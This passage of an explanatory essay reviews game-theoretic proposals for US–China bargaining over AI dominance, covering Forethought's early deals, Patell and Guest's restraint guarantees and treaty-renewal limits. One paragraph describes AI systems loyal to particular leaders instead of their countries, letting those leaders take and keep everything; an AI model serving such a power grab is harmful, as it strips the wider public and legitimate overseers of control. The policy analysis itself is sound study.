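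Powell's condition allows for both results, because a more destructive war can make a deal possible and a faster shift in power can prevent one. In the earlier example, war destroyed a fifth of what the two states shared, and bargaining failed because the shift in power was worth 264 and peace saved only 200. If war destroyed a quarter, the shift would be worth 247.5 and peace would save 250, so a deal would become possible. But if the rising state's chance of winning then went from 30 to 90 per cent instead of 70, the shift would be worth 382.5 and bargaining would fail again. The post doesn't show which effect would be larger.

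Forethought suggests making a deal before anyone knows who will win. Suppose that the United States and China each have a 50 per cent chance of dominating the other, and that the winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. If each side values every doubling of its resources equally, the gamble is worth the same to it as a guaranteed 100 units, so both would much prefer an agreement to take 5,000 each. Both would continue to prefer the even split until one side's chance of winning exceeded about 92 per cent.

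These results also depend on how governments value resources. A government that valued every unit equally would value the gamble at 5,000.5 and would have no reason to sign. In Aarne and Petrie's terms, its W would be 2, and with a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe their agreement would fail if the first defector's odds were above 0.56. Forethought's assumption gives a W of about 1.08, and at the same level of risk the agreement would hold whatever those odds were.

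Even a good early deal could still collapse once one side becomes confident of winning. Forethought's simplest solution is for both sides to grow at the same pace, so that neither can win by a single violation and each can punish small violations. This needs no AI authority and is close to an ordinary self-enforcing agreement, but Forethought worries that a state could amass the decisive technology in secret. Better detection would therefore help more here than in any of the other proposals.

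*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers what the United States could do if it expected to get far ahead in AI. Its rivals might attack early for fear that it would use its lead to end their independence. To reassure them, the United States could promise not to do this, write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the instructions that govern its AI models, or give a *foreclosure guarantee*, which means taking steps that would make it very difficult for the United States to end their independence.

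They acknowledge that an aggressive government could promise restraint, wait until it dominated and then break its word, since the gains could be much larger than any damage to its reputation. A government that meant its promise could be replaced by one that didn't, or could change its own mind once it had the power. But a rival may doubt that the United States will get so far ahead, or expect to catch up later, so a moderate increase in its confidence in the promise might be enough to prevent an attack. The authors therefore think restraint is more feasible when the future is uncertain, and very hard when American dominance is certain.

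### Making a bad settlement permanent

*Freeing Thucydides* acknowledges that a lasting settlement would serve whoever held power when it was made. If the AI systems were loyal to particular leaders instead of their countries, those leaders could take everything for themselves and keep it. It predicts that small agreements would grow into comprehensive, permanent ones, because parties that had found acceptable terms would prefer not to reopen them. It adds that parties that wanted flexibility could leave some matters open.

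Forethought proposes limits on early deals for similar reasons. A deal might cover only the resources that states could use in the next 20 years and be renegotiated near the end of that period. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories did not know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be. The parties could also agree to cancel a deal if a later AI model judged that they had made it unwisely. But Forethought accepts that an approaching end date could lead each side to race for a stronger bargaining position, the kind of race the deal was supposed to prevent.

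The CFE Treaty shows how quickly fixed terms can become outdated. Suppose an AI had been ordered in November 1990 to enforce the treaty's equal limits for NATO and the Warsaw Pact. After the Pact dissolved, the AI would have had to apply limits that no longer made sense or write new ones itself. Writing new ones would have required the power to decide where Russia could station troops and how much equipment NATO's new members could have, questions that NATO and Russia never settled.
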